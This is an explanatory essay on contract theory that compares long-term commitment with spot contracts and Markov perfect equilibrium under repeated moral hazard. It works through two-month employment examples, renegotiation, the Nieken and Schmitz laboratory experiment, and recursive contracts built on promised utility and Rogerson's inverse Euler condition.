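# What a Principal Gains by Committing to Future Pay: Long-Term Contracts and Markov Perfect Equilibrium under Repeated Moral Hazard

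## What does it mean to commit to future pay, and what is the alternative?

In contract theory, a *principal* pays an *agent* to do work. The principal cannot see the agent's action, only its results, which depend partly on luck, so she can tie pay to results but not to the action itself. Economists call this problem *moral hazard*. When the two deal with each other over many periods, the principal may be able to commit now to what she will pay later, or she may only be able to make a new offer each period. Her earnings can differ between the two cases even if the work is the same in every period.

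In *Repeated moral hazard and contracts with memory*, Nieken and Schmitz (2012) designed a laboratory experiment around an employment relationship simple enough to solve by hand. An employee works for two periods, say January and February. Each month he either works hard, at a personal cost of 20, or shirks at no cost. Hard work always succeeds, while shirking succeeds half the time. A success brings the employer 70 and a failure brings her nothing. Both the employer and the employee care only about expected money.

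If January were the only month, the employer would offer a bonus w for success and nothing for failure. The employee gets w − 20 from hard work and w/2 on average from shirking, so he works hard only if w − 20 ≥ w/2, which means w ≥ 40. This inequality is the *incentive constraint*, the requirement that the agent prefer the intended action to every other. With a bonus of 40, he gets 20 after subtracting his effort. If walking away is worth zero to him, that 20 is a *rent*, the amount he earns above the value of walking away.

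The employer would like the 20 back. She could pay him 20 for success and fine him 20 for failure, which would keep the gap between the two outcomes at 40 and leave him with no net gain. But *limited liability*, the rule that payments to the agent cannot be negative, prohibits the fine. More generally, *Providing Certainty* (2026) notes that in the standard model, a principal who faces no such rule can lower the wage at every output level without affecting the incentive constraint, which eliminates the agent's rent.

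Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, writes the one-period problem in a form that covers most of the literature. The agent chooses effort e at cost c(e), the result is x, and the principal pays s(x). Let A(e) = E[u(s(x)) | e] − c(e) be the utility the agent expects from effort e. The principal chooses e and s to

- maximise E[x − s(x) | e],
- subject to A(e) ≥ A(e′) for every other effort e′,
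- and A(e) ≥ U.

The middle line is the incentive constraint, and U in the last line is what the agent can get elsewhere. The function u describes his attitude to risk. The principal has to compensate a risk-averse agent for pay that depends on luck, so stronger incentives cost her more. Holmström lists the cases in which hidden effort costs her nothing. In one, the agent is risk-neutral and can rent the whole operation for a fixed fee and keep what it earns. In another, some result could never follow from the right effort, so it proves that the agent shirked. The two-month example has both features, since the employee is risk-neutral and a failure proves that he shirked. Hidden effort is costly there only because of limited liability, which means that the employee cannot pay a fee up front and the employer cannot punish him for failing.

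### Two timelines

Under *full commitment*, the principal sets the later payments for every possible history of results at the start and never changes them. A *spot contract* covers only the current period.

| | Full commitment | Spot contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Before January | The principal announces pay for both months, for every possible history of results. The agent accepts or leaves. | Nobody promises anything binding. |
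| January | The agent chooses his effort. Both see the result, and the principal pays according to the schedule. | The principal offers pay for January only. The agent chooses his effort, both see the result, and she pays. |
| February | The agent, knowing January's result, chooses his effort. The principal pays according to the schedule, which may depend on both results. | The principal makes a new offer for February only. The agent chooses his effort, both see the result, and she pays. |

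The full schedule for two months contains six numbers: pay after a success or a failure in January, and pay after each of the four possible pairs of results in February. For ten months it contains 2,046. A principal with spot contracts picks only two numbers each month. Economists keep long-term schedules manageable by tracking the agent's *promised utility*, the expected future utility he is still due under the contract.

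In the example, the committed employer does best by paying 60 if both months succeed and nothing otherwise. After a success in January, the employee gets 60 − 20 = 40 from working hard in February and 30 from shirking, so he works. Working hard in both months gives him 60 − 40 = 20. If he shirks in January, he has a one-half chance of succeeding and getting the 40, which is also worth 20. A prize of 60 is therefore just enough to make him work hard in both months. Two separate bonuses would cost the employer 80 for the same work.

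All this assumes that the principal will actually pay. The usual justification, as Hart and Holmstrom describe it in *The theory of contracts*, is that courts punish breach heavily enough that no rational party breaks the contract. They find this consistent but unsatisfactory, because it treats some terms as free to enforce and all others as impossible to enforce. Full commitment is best read as a benchmark for the most a principal could earn if enforcement were never a problem.

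### The payoff-relevant state

With spot contracts, the prediction for February depends on which parts of the past the principal takes into account. Maskin and Tirole (2001), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium*, begin with a game in which it is obvious which parts those should be. In each period, the players' options and payoffs depend only on a state and their current actions, which together also determine the next period's state. The current state is therefore the only part of the history that directly affects what anyone can do or earn from then on. A Markov strategy makes a player's choice depend on that state alone.

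Maskin and Tirole derive the state from the game, whereas economists had mostly chosen it by hand for each model. They group histories so that, if all the other players treat the histories in a group alike, the remaining player ranks his own plans for the future the same way after each of them. Under a mild condition there is exactly one coarsest grouping, and its groups are the *payoff-relevant states*. In a *Markov perfect equilibrium*, every player uses a Markov strategy, and the strategies are best replies to one another from every point onward, including points that play never reaches.

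They also supply a test that is easier to use. Two histories h and h′ belong to the same state if they leave the same actions open and if, for every player and every possible future f,

u(h′, f) = α · u(h, f) + β,

where α is positive and β does not depend on the player's own choices.

Under this test, an unenforced promise is not part of the state. Suppose that in one history the employer said before January that she would pay 60 for two successes, that in another she said nothing, and that January went equally well in both. In February she can offer the same bonuses in either history, and the employee can respond in the same ways. Each combination of bonus, effort and result also leaves each of them with the same money in one history as in the other. So α is one, β is zero, and the two histories are the same state. A Markov principal therefore makes the same offer after both. Wages already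 paid are not part of the state either, if the employee has spent them, because they only add a constant to payoffs. His savings and a half-finished project are part of it, because they change what he can do or earn next. An enforceable promise would be too, because a court order to pay 60 changes the options the employer has in February.

Once the January work has succeeded, the employer has a reason to break her promise. A bonus of 40 is enough to get hard work in February, and the other 20 would reward effort the employee has already made in January. Her plan is *time-inconsistent*: it was best for her at the start but no longer is. The employee can foresee this. If he expects a February bonus of 40, and therefore a rent of 20, whatever happens in January, the promise gives him no reason to work that month. The employer then has to pay a separate bonus of 40 for January.

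The same difficulty arises outside moral hazard. In *Persuaded Search* (2023), a seller of information would like to charge a buyer once, at the start, and then give him information for free. Without long-term commitment, she would charge him again in later periods, so he never accepts the deal.

In the two-month example, the restriction to Markov strategies doesn't change the answer. Nobody can punish the employer after February, the last month, so reasoning backwards from the end gives the same result. The restriction matters a great deal when there is no final period. Without it, the employee could work hard for as long as the employer keeps her word, and she could keep her word because he would otherwise stop. Maskin and Tirole call this "bootstrapping", where each player conditions on something only because the others do, and Markov strategies exclude it. They defend the exclusion mainly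 on grounds of simplicity, since Markov strategies are the simplest that are consistent with rationality.

Maskin and Tirole quote Ariel Rubinstein's objection to this simplicity. In his bargaining example, a player has demanded 60% of the surplus seventeen times in a row, yet the opponent still expects a demand of 50% next time. An employee who has seen seventeen promises kept and expects nothing from the eighteenth would be in much the same position. Maskin and Tirole reply that Rubinstein is describing players who are unsure of each other's preferences, and that the version of Markov perfect equilibrium suited to such games does let beliefs change with experience. That seems right as a defence of the definition, but the simple Markov benchmark used here still describes a principal with no reputation. Comparing it with full commitment will therefore attribute to commitment some gains that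 a good reputation might have achieved anyway.

There is also a technical gap, because Maskin and Tirole's definition covers games in which everyone has seen all earlier actions, and the principal does not see hidden effort. This is harmless in the two-month example, where January's effort has no effect in February, but it matters more when effort has lasting effects. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026), an entrepreneur searches for a breakthrough, and an investor cannot see how many approaches he has opened, although that number affects the chance of success from then on. With spot contracts, the investor sets the entrepreneur's share of the prize for the current moment. The entrepreneur sees the share and decides how fast to open new approaches, and play continues unless the breakthrough arrives. With full commitment, the investor announces the whole path of shares at the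 start. If both know how hard the problem is, there is a Markov perfect equilibrium in which she offers the same share every period.

### The value of dynamic commitment

The *value of dynamic commitment* is the principal's payoff under full commitment minus her payoff in the Markov perfect equilibrium with spot contracts. It cannot be negative if she could write the spot offers into her schedule and get the same response from the agent. It measures only the principal's gain. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) notes that a contract affects both the size of the pie and its division, and the principal can gain from either.

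The two-month example shows how much this matters. In the experiment, the smallest bonus an employer could offer for a single success was 25, and with that minimum her best spot offer is 40 each month. Nieken and Schmitz mention in a footnote that she would do better to pay nothing and accept shirking, if the rules allowed it. The last row below shows the results for that case.

| | Principal | Agent | Total |
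|---|---|---|---|
| Full commitment, 60 for two successes | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Spot contracts, bonus of at least 25 | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Spot contracts, bonus of zero allowed | 70 | 0 | 70 |

With the floor, commitment gains the employer 20, all of it from the employee's rent. He works hard in both months with or without commitment, so the total stays at 100. Without the floor, commitment raises the total by 30, of which the employer gets 10 and the employee 20, because a spot employer would not have found his effort worth paying for. The floor matters here only because a success is worth 70. If a success were worth more than 80, the employer would choose the bonus of 40 even without a floor, and commitment would again only move rent.

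Salanie and Rey (1990), in *Long-term, Short-term and Renegotiation*, instead measure the value of commitment by the efficiency the parties lose when long-term contracts are unavailable. By that measure, commitment is worth nothing in the example with the floor, though the employer would pay up to 20 for it. The two measures agree when the agent gets exactly his outside value under both timelines, because any gain to the principal is then a gain in the total. They differ when the agent earns a rent, as he usually does under limited liability.

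According to *The Multiperiod Principal-Agent Problem*, a long-term contract can improve on short-term ones only if, in some future circumstance, it commits the principal or the agent to a lower payoff than a new short-term contract would give them at that point. The employer's schedule does this to both. After a success in January, she earns 70 − 60 = 10 in February, whereas a new spot contract would earn her at least 30. After a failure, the employee gets nothing in February, whereas a new contract with a bonus of 40 would give him a rent of 20.

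Much of the literature studies partial commitment. The principal and agent may sign a long-term contract but stay free to rewrite it whenever both agree, as in the repeated game in *Renegotiation of long-term contracts as part of an implicit agreement* (Kostadinov, 2021). Commitment may also bind only one side. In *Optimal Insurance with Limited Commitment in a Finite Horizon* (2018), the insurer must keep the contract but the customer may leave it, and the customer gets partial insurance instead of the full insurance he would get if both were committed. Or the principal may keep a promise that no court would enforce, because she would lose the agent's future cooperation if she broke it. Hart and Holmstrom expect long relationships to bring their largest advantages in such cases, where results are hard to verify.

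## Why can a promise about later pay do more than the same money offered later?

The two-month job in Nieken and Schmitz shows where the gain from commitment comes from. The arithmetic is simpler if a success is worth 100 to the employer instead of 70. Everything else stays the same, including the effort cost of 20, and neither side discounts February's payoffs.

If a success is worth 100, an employer who can only write spot contracts prefers to pay the bonus of 40 and get hard work. She keeps 60 a month, compared with 50 if she paid nothing and accepted shirking. Over two months she earns 120, and the employee gets a rent of 20 each month.

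Under full commitment, she can instead promise a prize W if both months succeed and nothing otherwise. After a success in January, the employee works hard in February if

W − 20 ≥ W/2, which means W ≥ 40.

After a failure in January he has nothing left to win, so he shirks. He works hard in January if doing so in both months is at least as good as shirking first and hoping for a lucky success:

W − 40 ≥ ½(W − 20), which means W ≥ 60.

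A prize of 60 satisfies both constraints. The employer earns 200 − 60 = 140, and the employee gets 60 − 40 = 20 after the cost of effort. Two months of hard work produce 200 and cost 40 in effort, so the total surplus is 160 with or without commitment. Commitment therefore raises the employer's profit by 20 and lowers the employee's rent by the same amount.

### Where the 20 comes from

Hard work raises the chance of success from one half to one and costs the employee 20. To get hard work in any month, the employer must therefore make success worth 40 more to the employee than failure. For January's effort, the employer can provide some or all of that 40 through better prospects in February.

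With spot contracts, the employee gets February's rent of 20 no matter how January went, so the employer gets only February's work in return.

With the prize of 60, February is worth 40 to him after a success and zero after a failure, which is the gap needed to get him to work in January. Half of the 40 is rent he would have received in February anyway. The employer has made that rent depend on January's result, so she only has to add another 20 to get two months of work.

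Without that condition, the same 60 motivates much less work. If she splits it into two separate bonuses of 30, the employee shirks in both months, because each month he would net 10 from working hard and an average of 15 from shirking. If she pays no January bonus and offers 60 for a February success whatever happened in January, he works hard in February but has no reason to work in January.

No other schedule earns her more than 140. A failure in January cannot leave the employee with less than zero, so he will work that month only if a success is worth at least 40 to him. He then keeps at least 20 of the 160, which leaves her at most 140. If she doesn't motivate him to work in January, the total value created over the two months is at most 50 + 80 = 130.

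She can also pay the money earlier. Suppose she pays 20 at once for a January success, offers 40 for a February success if January succeeded, and offers nothing if January failed. After a January success the employee has 20 in hand and a February worth 20 to him, so the gap is still 40 and the total cost still 60. The employee in this example does not care when he is paid, but a risk-averse employee would, because he wants steady consumption. That preference gives long contracts a second source of gain.

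### The cost of the threat

Both schedules depend on a threat to leave the employee without incentives in February if January fails. Ohlendorf and Schmitz (2012), in *Repeated Moral Hazard and Contracts with Memory: The Case of Risk-Neutrality*, study this problem for a risk-neutral principal and a risk-neutral agent with no wealth. They describe the second period's incentives as a carrot and a stick for the first. The agent works harder in the second period after a first-period success than after a failure, although the two periods have no technical connection.

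In the example, punishing failure costs the employer nothing because an employee who works hard never fails. Suppose instead that hard work succeeds nine times in ten, and that a success is worth 200, so that a spot employer still wants effort. Hard work now raises the chance of success by 0.4, so the spot bonus rises to 50, the monthly rent is 0.9 × 50 − 20 = 25, and the employer earns 135 a month, or 270 in all.

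By committing to a prize of about 78 for two successes, the employer can make February worth 50 to the employee after a January success and nothing after a failure. His total rent falls from 50 to 25. But in one case out of ten he works hard in January, fails anyway, and then shirks in February, which lowers that month's surplus from 160 to 100. Commitment therefore reduces their combined expected payoff by 6. Because the employee loses 25, the employer still gains 19 and earns 289.

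Under such a contract, successes would come in streaks. Work in February succeeds nine times in ten after a good January but only half the time after a bad one, even though luck in one month doesn't affect luck in the next. Ohlendorf (2009), in *Essays on Optimal Contracts and Renegotiation*, calls this the "hot hand" effect, after the belief that a basketball player who has just scored is more likely to score again.

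*Multiperiod Contracting and Salesperson Effort Profiles* applies similar reasoning to sales staff, with two independent periods and a risk-neutral agent protected by limited liability. A firm may deliberately choose a contract that leads salespeople to give up after a bad start, even though this looks like bad management. Under other conditions, the best contract leads them to ease off after a good start or put off their effort until late. When pay cannot be negative, an optimal contract can therefore produce patterns other than carrot and stick.

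### What the employer would rather do in February

In the simpler case, hard work always succeeds and a success is worth 100. If no court will enforce the prize of 60, the employer is tempted to cut it to 40 after a January success, as she was when a success was worth 70. Unlike in that case, she is also tempted to change her plan after a January failure. She had planned to offer nothing and earn 50 on average, but a new offer of 40 would earn her 60.

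In the Markov perfect equilibrium she therefore offers 40 after either result, and an employee who foresees this gives the announced prize no weight.

The version that pays 20 in January shows more clearly that the plan needs to bind the principal only after a failure. After a January success, she owes 40 for February, which she would have offered anyway, so she has no reason to break her word. After a January failure, she would like to be more generous than she promised.

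When a success is worth 70 instead of 100, a spot employer finds effort too expensive and offers nothing in February. Her threat to offer nothing after a failure is therefore credible without commitment, but her promise of a reward after a success is not. This is why, without the minimum bonus, commitment raises total surplus at a value of 70, while at 100 it only redistributes rent.

### When both sides can agree to change the contract

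Courts can enforce the prize of 60, and the employee will not agree to a lower one after a January success. But courts do not normally stop two parties from replacing a contract when both want to.

After a January failure, with a success worth 100, both of them do. Under the original contract the employer expects 50 from February and the employee expects nothing. If she offers a new bonus of 40, she gets 60 and he gets 20. Assume that she makes the offer and he can only accept or refuse. He accepts, and he can see this coming in January. Failure no longer leaves him with nothing, and his January constraint becomes

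W − 40 ≥ ½(W − 20) + ½ × 20, which means W ≥ 80.

The prize has to rise from 60 to 80, and the employer's profit falls to 120, the same as she earns with spot contracts. If she gave up on January's effort, she would earn only 50 + 60 = 110.

A contract is *renegotiation-proof* if the two parties would never both want to replace it. As Nieken and Schmitz point out, the contract with the prize of 60 is renegotiation-proof when a success is worth 70. After a failure, the employer would earn 70 − 40 = 30 by restoring the employee's incentives and 70/2 = 35 by letting him shirk, so she keeps the contract. If a success is worth V, she restores incentives when V − 40 > V/2, that is, when V > 80.

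The table gives her total profit for four values of V. The spot column allows her to offer a bonus of zero.

| Value of a success | Full commitment | Long contract, open to renegotiation | Spot contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 80 | 80 | 70 |
| 79 | 98 | 98 | 79 |
| 81 | 102 | 82 | 82 |
| 100 | 140 | 120 | 120 |

An enforceable contract that the parties can renegotiate gives the principal as much as full commitment would below 80, but no more than spot contracts above it. The break is this sharp partly because the employee is assumed either to work or to shirk. According to Nieken and Schmitz, when the employee can vary his effort continuously, the best contract typically still makes later pay depend on earlier results, even if the parties can renegotiate.

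The table also shows the employer earning less from a better project. When the value of a success rises from 79 to 81, the surplus from two months of hard work rises from 118 to 122, but her profit falls from 98 to 82. At 81, they both know that she will want the employee working in February even if he fails in January, so she cannot threaten him with an idle month. If the project needed an outlay of 90 before January, she would pay it if a success were worth 79 but not if it were worth 81.

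Ohlendorf and Schmitz reach this conclusion in a more general model, where a project may be "too good" to be financed if the parties cannot rule out renegotiation. *Repeated Moral Hazard, Limited Liability, and Renegotiation*, an earlier version of the paper, describes a principal who can invest in each of the two periods. The outlay in the example is simpler, but the reason for the refusal is the same.

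An employee can also be "overqualified", in their phrase, meaning that the employer would earn more from someone who finds the work harder. If a success is still worth 79 but hard work costs the employee 19 instead of 20, the spot bonus falls to 38. After a January failure, the employer restores his incentives, because she would earn 79 − 38 = 41 by doing so and only 39.5 by letting him shirk. The prize for two successes must then be 76, which leaves her 158 − 76 = 82. She would have earned 98 from the employee whose effort costs 20, because she can credibly refuse to restore his incentives after a failure.

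These results show that the principal can prefer a worse project or a less able agent, though in the example she does so only over a limited range. Her profit under renegotiation approaches 100 as V rises towards 80, drops to just above 80 once V passes 80, and returns to 100 when V reaches 90. She therefore prefers any project with successes worth more than 90 to every project with successes worth less than 80.

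An employer on the wrong side of the break would pay for a contract that nobody could modify. Schmitz (2005), in *Should Contractual Clauses that Forbid Renegotiation Always be Enforced?*, notes that some researchers have proposed allowing such contracts, which current contract law does not permit. He is more cautious, because the chance of renegotiation limits an employer's power to distort the work to cut the employee's rent. That limit might matter in the variant where hard work sometimes fails, since a ban on renegotiation there would earn the employer 19 and cost the employee 25.

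### The experiment

Nieken and Schmitz ran the version in which a success is worth 70 as an experiment with 358 students at the University of Cologne. They paired each employer with one employee at random and anonymously, and each pair played the two periods only once, so nobody could build a reputation. Payoffs were in "taler", with seven taler to the euro, and participants earned €9.15 on average in a session of about 45 minutes.

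Before the first period, each employer chose one of eight binding wage schemes. Four paid a separate bonus of 25, 30, 35 or 40 for each success. The other four were contracts with memory, in which pay in the second period depended on the result of the first. They paid 50, 60, 70 or 80 if both periods succeeded and nothing otherwise. Each of these prizes is twice one of the bonuses, so an employee who succeeds twice gets 60 from either two bonuses of 30 or a single prize of 60. The two schemes in each pair differ only in whether a single success is paid.

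| Scheme | Employers choosing it | Predicted profit | Average profit | Worked in period 1 | Worked in period 2 after a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 per success | 15 | 45 | 51.00 | 1 of 15 | 0 of 7 |
| 30 per success | 12 | 40 | 56.67 | 2 of 12 | 1 of 7 |
| 35 per success | 16 | 35 | 37.19 | 3 of 16 | 1 of 9 |
| 40 per success | 13 | 60 | 46.15 | 6 of 13 | 7 of 10 |
| 50 for two | 36 | 62.5 | 65.56 | 10 of 36 | 11 of 20 |
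| 60 for two | 22 | 80 | 71.82 | 16 of 22 | 14 of 18 |
| 70 for two | 40 | 70 | 68.25 | 38 of 40 | 32 of 38 |
| 80 for two | 25 | 60 | 56.40 | 21 of 25 | 20 of 22 |

In all four pairs, employers earned more with the condition than without it. Nieken and Schmitz count three of the four differences as statistically significant, although the comparison of 30 with 60 is borderline (p = 0.054). Employers were also lucky under the bonus of 30. Their average profit implies 17 successes in 24 periods, but employees worked hard in only three of those periods, which would normally produce between 13 and 14. The real advantage of the prize of 60 over two bonuses of 30 is therefore probably larger than the 15 taler in the table.

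The employees mostly responded to the prizes as the incentive constraints predict. A prize of 50 is large enough to motivate hard work in February but not in January, because working hard in both months would leave the employee with 10, while shirking in January would leave him with 15 on average. Only 28% of employees worked hard in January when the prize was 50, compared with 73% at 60 and 95% at 70.

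Under the memory contracts, 77 of the 98 employees who succeeded in the first period worked in the second, compared with 2 of the 25 who failed. Some of that gap might reflect differences between the employees, since those who work hard in one period succeed more often and may be more inclined to work in the next. The same sorting should occur under the schemes without memory, but there 9 of 33 employees worked after a success and 4 of 23 after a failure, and Nieken and Schmitz find no significant effect of the first result in their regressions. Most of the gap under the memory contracts therefore seems to come from the contracts.

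### Why so few employers chose the best contract

The employers followed the theory less closely. Sixty-nine percent chose a contract with memory, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. The prize of 60 earned employers the most on average, as predicted, but only 12.29% chose it. The most popular choice was 70. When Nieken and Schmitz asked participants to explain their decisions, many employers said that half of the 140 from two successes was a fair offer.

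Choosing 70 rather than 60 may have been a mistake, but it cost the average employer only 3.57 taler, or about 50 euro cents, because employees were more likely to work for the larger prize. A prize of 60 makes the employee exactly indifferent between working and shirking in January, so almost anything else he cares about can decide which he does.

Nieken and Schmitz examine one such motive with a standard model of fairness, in which people dislike earning less than the other person and, usually to a smaller degree, dislike earning more. By their calculations, an employee who dislikes being behind even slightly will shirk in January if offered 60. If offered 70, he will still work unless being one taler behind bothers him more than losing 0.4 taler. An entirely selfish employer who suspected a little envy would therefore also offer 70, so the popularity of that offer does not by itself show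 that employers were generous.

No fairness motive in the model, however strong or weak, explains the 15% of employers in the table who offered separate bonuses of 25 or 30, or the employees who worked in the first period for a prize of 50. Nieken and Schmitz attribute these choices to error, and they fit a model in which people make mistakes, but less often when they would lose more by them. With purely selfish players, the model gets 45% of the way from the fit of random choice to the best possible fit to the data. Adding fairness raises this to 68%.

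In the fitted model, each taler by which a player is ahead bothers him as much as losing a third of a taler, while the estimated dislike of being behind is close to zero. This supports the employers' own account that they gave up money to avoid taking too much. It fits less well with the idea that they feared envious employees. But Nieken and Schmitz estimate one set of preferences for everyone, so a few envious employees might not show up in the estimates.

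### How far the experiment tests commitment

The experiment compares contracts with and without memory, and the employer has full commitment in both cases. Under the contracts without memory, she fixed both bonuses before the first period, whereas under spot contracts she would choose the second bonus after seeing the first result. If the players are selfish, the prediction is the same given the minimum bonus of 25, because she would offer 40 in both periods. But real employers who chose the second bonus later might have used it to reward a success or punish a failure, and real employees might have expected them to.

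An employer who had promised 60 also could not cut it to 40 after a first success. The experiment therefore provides no evidence on how often employers would make such a cut if they could, or how much weight employees would give to a promise that nobody enforces. The Markov perfect equilibrium predicts that employees would give it none, and the value of dynamic commitment depends most heavily on this prediction.

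The absence of a zero bonus also matters. In theory, an employer who paid nothing and accepted shirking would earn 70 taler. In the laboratory, employers who offered the prize of 60 earned 71.82, less than 2 taler more. Some employees might have worked without a bonus, in which case an employer who paid nothing would have earned more than 70.

Other experiments don't test this directly either. Nieken and Schmitz knew of only one other experiment on how wages are spread over time, by Huck, Seltzer and Wallace. In the model behind it, the employer can work out the employee's effort from his output, so effort isn't truly hidden. Hoppe and Schmitz (2018), in *Hidden Action and Outcome Contractibility*, had 754 participants negotiate their own contracts instead of choosing from a list, but only for a single period. A direct test would have to let one group of employers make a new offer after the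 first result, including an offer of nothing, and compare their profits with those of employers who had committed to later pay at the start.

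## How does a long contract become a series of one-period problems?

The two-month job is easy to solve because it has few histories. If a job has no last month, the list of histories never ends, and a principal with full commitment has to fix pay for all of them in advance. Tying each month's pay to that month's result alone would shorten the list, but a condition Rogerson published in 1985 implies that this is generally not the best contract if the agent is risk-averse.

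Spear and Srivastava (1987) showed in *On Repeated Moral Hazard with Discounting* that a single number, the agent's promised utility, can replace the history. If the contract's terms are based on this number, the same rules for effort, pay and new promises apply in every period, and the principal's problem reduces to a one-period problem.

### One number in place of the history

In the two-month job, the contract with the prize of 60 is worth 20 to the employee at the start, 40 after a success in January and nothing after a failure. He only needs to know the last two values to decide whether to work in January. Paying 20 of the prize in January changes neither value, so he has the same reason to work.

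Sannikov (2007), in *A Continuous-Time Version of the Principal-Agent Problem*, gives the general argument. If, after any history, the principal replaces the rest of the contract with another that is worth the same to the agent, his earlier incentives do not change, because they depended only on what reaching that history was worth to him. If the replacement earned the principal more, the original contract was not optimal. So after every history, the rest of an optimal contract must be the most profitable way to deliver the value she has promised him. The argument fails if the agent can save in secret, because the value of the rest of the contract to him then depends on savings that the principal cannot see.

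This number carries over from one period to the next only if the principal is committed to it, because a Markov principal ignores promises that nothing enforces.

### The problem the principal solves each period

Suppose the relationship lasts forever, the principal is risk-neutral, and both sides discount payoffs by a factor β < 1 each period. The agent gets utility u(c) from pay c and disutility h(a) from effort a. Result q occurs with probability p(q | a).

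At the start of a period, the principal owes the agent w. She chooses the effort a that she wants and, for each result q, the current pay c(q) and the new promise w′(q). Her problem is to

- maximise v(w) = Σ p(q | a) [q − c(q) + β v(w′(q))],
- subject to w = Σ p(q | a) [u(c(q)) + β w′(q)] − h(a),
- and, for every other effort â, w ≥ Σ p(q | â) [u(c(q)) + β w′(q)] − h(â).

In the first line, v(w) is the most she can earn when she owes w. For each result q, she receives q, pays c(q) and then owes w′(q), which determines what she can earn from the next period on. The function v appears on both sides because the next period's problem is the same as this one except for the amount she owes. To find v, one can start with a guess, solve the one-period problem for every w, use the resulting values as the next guess, and repeat until they stop changing.

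The second line is the *promise-keeping constraint*, which requires current pay and new promises to give the agent exactly the utility the principal promised earlier. She can pay less now only if she promises more for later.

The last line is the incentive constraint. It has the same form as in a one-period job, except that the reward for a result is u(c(q)) + βw′(q) instead of u(c(q)). The principal therefore has two ways to reward a good result, and the agent cares only about their sum.

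The two-month job has no discounting and no January pay. The new promises in January are 40 after a success and 0 after a failure. Promise-keeping holds because 40 − 20 = 20. The incentive constraint holds because shirking would give the worker half of 40, which is also 20. If a success is worth 100, an employer who owes 40 in February can get hard work and keep 100 − 60 = 40. Adding the 100 from January gives her the total of 140 found earlier.

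When the contract begins, the principal owes nothing, so she chooses the first promise herself. The promise must be worth at least what the agent can get elsewhere, and she offers more if a larger promise earns her more, as it does in the two-month job. In later periods, she must deliver the w she inherits, under the promise-keeping constraint. Without commitment, she would choose a new promise each period. In *Recursive Contracts and Endogenously Incomplete Markets*, Golosov, Tsyvinski and Werquin (2016) use the same kind of recursion for social insurance, company finance and international lending. They warn that some of the standard arguments behind it fail when the principal cannot commit.

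The recursion also shows how she should divide a reward between the present and the future. Lambert's slides on the Spear and Srivastava paper, *On Repeated Moral Hazard with Discounting*, set out two conditions for the best contract:

1/u′(c(q)) = λ + μ · pₐ(q | a)/p(q | a), and

−v′(w′(q)) = 1/u′(c(q)).

Here 1/u′(c) is the extra current pay needed to give the agent one more unit of utility. The ratio pₐ/p is the proportional change in the probability of result q when effort rises slightly, so it is positive for results that higher effort makes more likely. The number μ measures how costly the incentive constraint is, and λ, the *promise multiplier*, is the cost to the principal of owing the agent one more unit of utility.

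In the second condition, −v′(w′(q)) is the cost of giving him one more unit through the new promise. If that were cheaper than giving it through current pay, she would pay less now and promise more, so the two costs are equal at the optimum.

These conditions assume that the agent's best effort is the one at which his marginal gain equals his marginal cost. If higher output is also always stronger evidence of effort, pay and promised utility both rise with output. Spear and Srivastava found a critical level of output at which promised utility stays the same from one period to the next. It rises if output is above that level and falls if output is below it.

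### Rogerson's condition

Rogerson's condition comes from asking whether the principal could save money by shifting some of the agent's utility between periods. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Inverse Euler equation and Savings Distortions* derive it for two periods. Let u₀ be the agent's utility from pay today and u₁ his utility from pay tomorrow, which depends on tomorrow's result. Suppose the principal lowers u₀ by βΔ and raises u₁ by Δ after every result. Gaining Δ tomorrow is worth βΔ to the agent today, which offsets his loss whatever effort he chooses. His total utility and the ranking of his options don't change, so the new contract still satisfies both constraints.

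If C(u) is the pay that gives him utility u, the principal's cost after the change is

C(u₀ − βΔ) + β E[C(u₁ + Δ)].

If the original contract was optimal, no small Δ in either direction can reduce this cost, so its derivative at Δ = 0 must be zero. That means C′(u₀) = E[C′(u₁)]. Since C is the inverse of the utility function, C′ is 1/u′, and the condition becomes

1/u′(c₀) = E[1/u′(c₁)].

The inverse of the agent's marginal utility today equals the expected inverse of the agent's marginal utility tomorrow. In a longer relationship, the same argument applies after every history, with the expectation conditional on that history. The principal must be able to lower pay as well as raise it, so the condition can fail where limited liability holds pay at zero.

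The lecture notes *Dynamic Moral Hazard* use the condition to show why the best contract has memory. Suppose that second-period pay did not depend on the first result. The right-hand side would then be the same after every first result, so first-period pay would have to be the same too. The agent would be fully insured in the first period and have no reason to work.

For example, let u(c) = 2√c, so that 1/u′(c) = √c, and ignore discounting. Suppose the agent gets 100 today and either 64 or 144 tomorrow, with equal chance. The square root of pay is 10 today and averages 10 tomorrow (either 8 or 12), so the condition holds. Average pay rises from 100 today to 104 tomorrow.

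The agent would like to save because his marginal utility is 1/10 = 0.100 today and on average ½(1/8 + 1/12) = 0.104 tomorrow. If he could save at zero interest, he would set aside about 4 of his 100. An optimal contract prevents this because savings weaken incentives. An extra unit of money raises his utility by 1/8 after a failure but only 1/12 after a success, so savings narrow the utility gap between the two outcomes. The agent wants to save whenever tomorrow's pay is uncertain and Rogerson's condition holds.

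Whether average pay rises depends on the agent's utility function. With logarithmic utility, 1/u′(c) is c, and average pay stays constant. If the agent is more risk-averse, for example with u(c) = −1/c, average pay falls. *Dynamic Moral Hazard* calls the contract "front-loaded" because the agent wants to save. In the example, his average pay still rises, so the contract is front-loaded only compared with what he would choose for himself. Sannikov considers the condition uninformative about the path of wages because very different paths satisfy it.

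### Why spreading a reward makes incentives cheaper

In the two-month job, the employer gained by making February's rent depend on January's result. If the agent is risk-averse, she can also gain by spreading each reward over time.

Suppose the agent has the same utility function, succeeds half the time if he works, and works only if success gives him at least 8 more units of utility than failure. If the principal pays the whole reward at once, she can offer 144 for success and 64 for failure. These payments average 104, but a guaranteed payment of 100 would give him the same average utility, so the risk costs her 4. She could instead divide the 8 units equally among several periods, still without discounting.

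| Periods covered by the reward | Pay per period after success | Pay per period after failure | Cost of risk per period | Total cost of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144 | 64 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 121 | 81 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 110.25 | 90.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 10 | 104.04 | 96.04 | 0.04 | 0.4 |

The cost of risk rises with the square of the gap in utility. Halving the gap cuts the cost per period to a quarter, and the principal bears it for twice as many periods, so the total cost halves.

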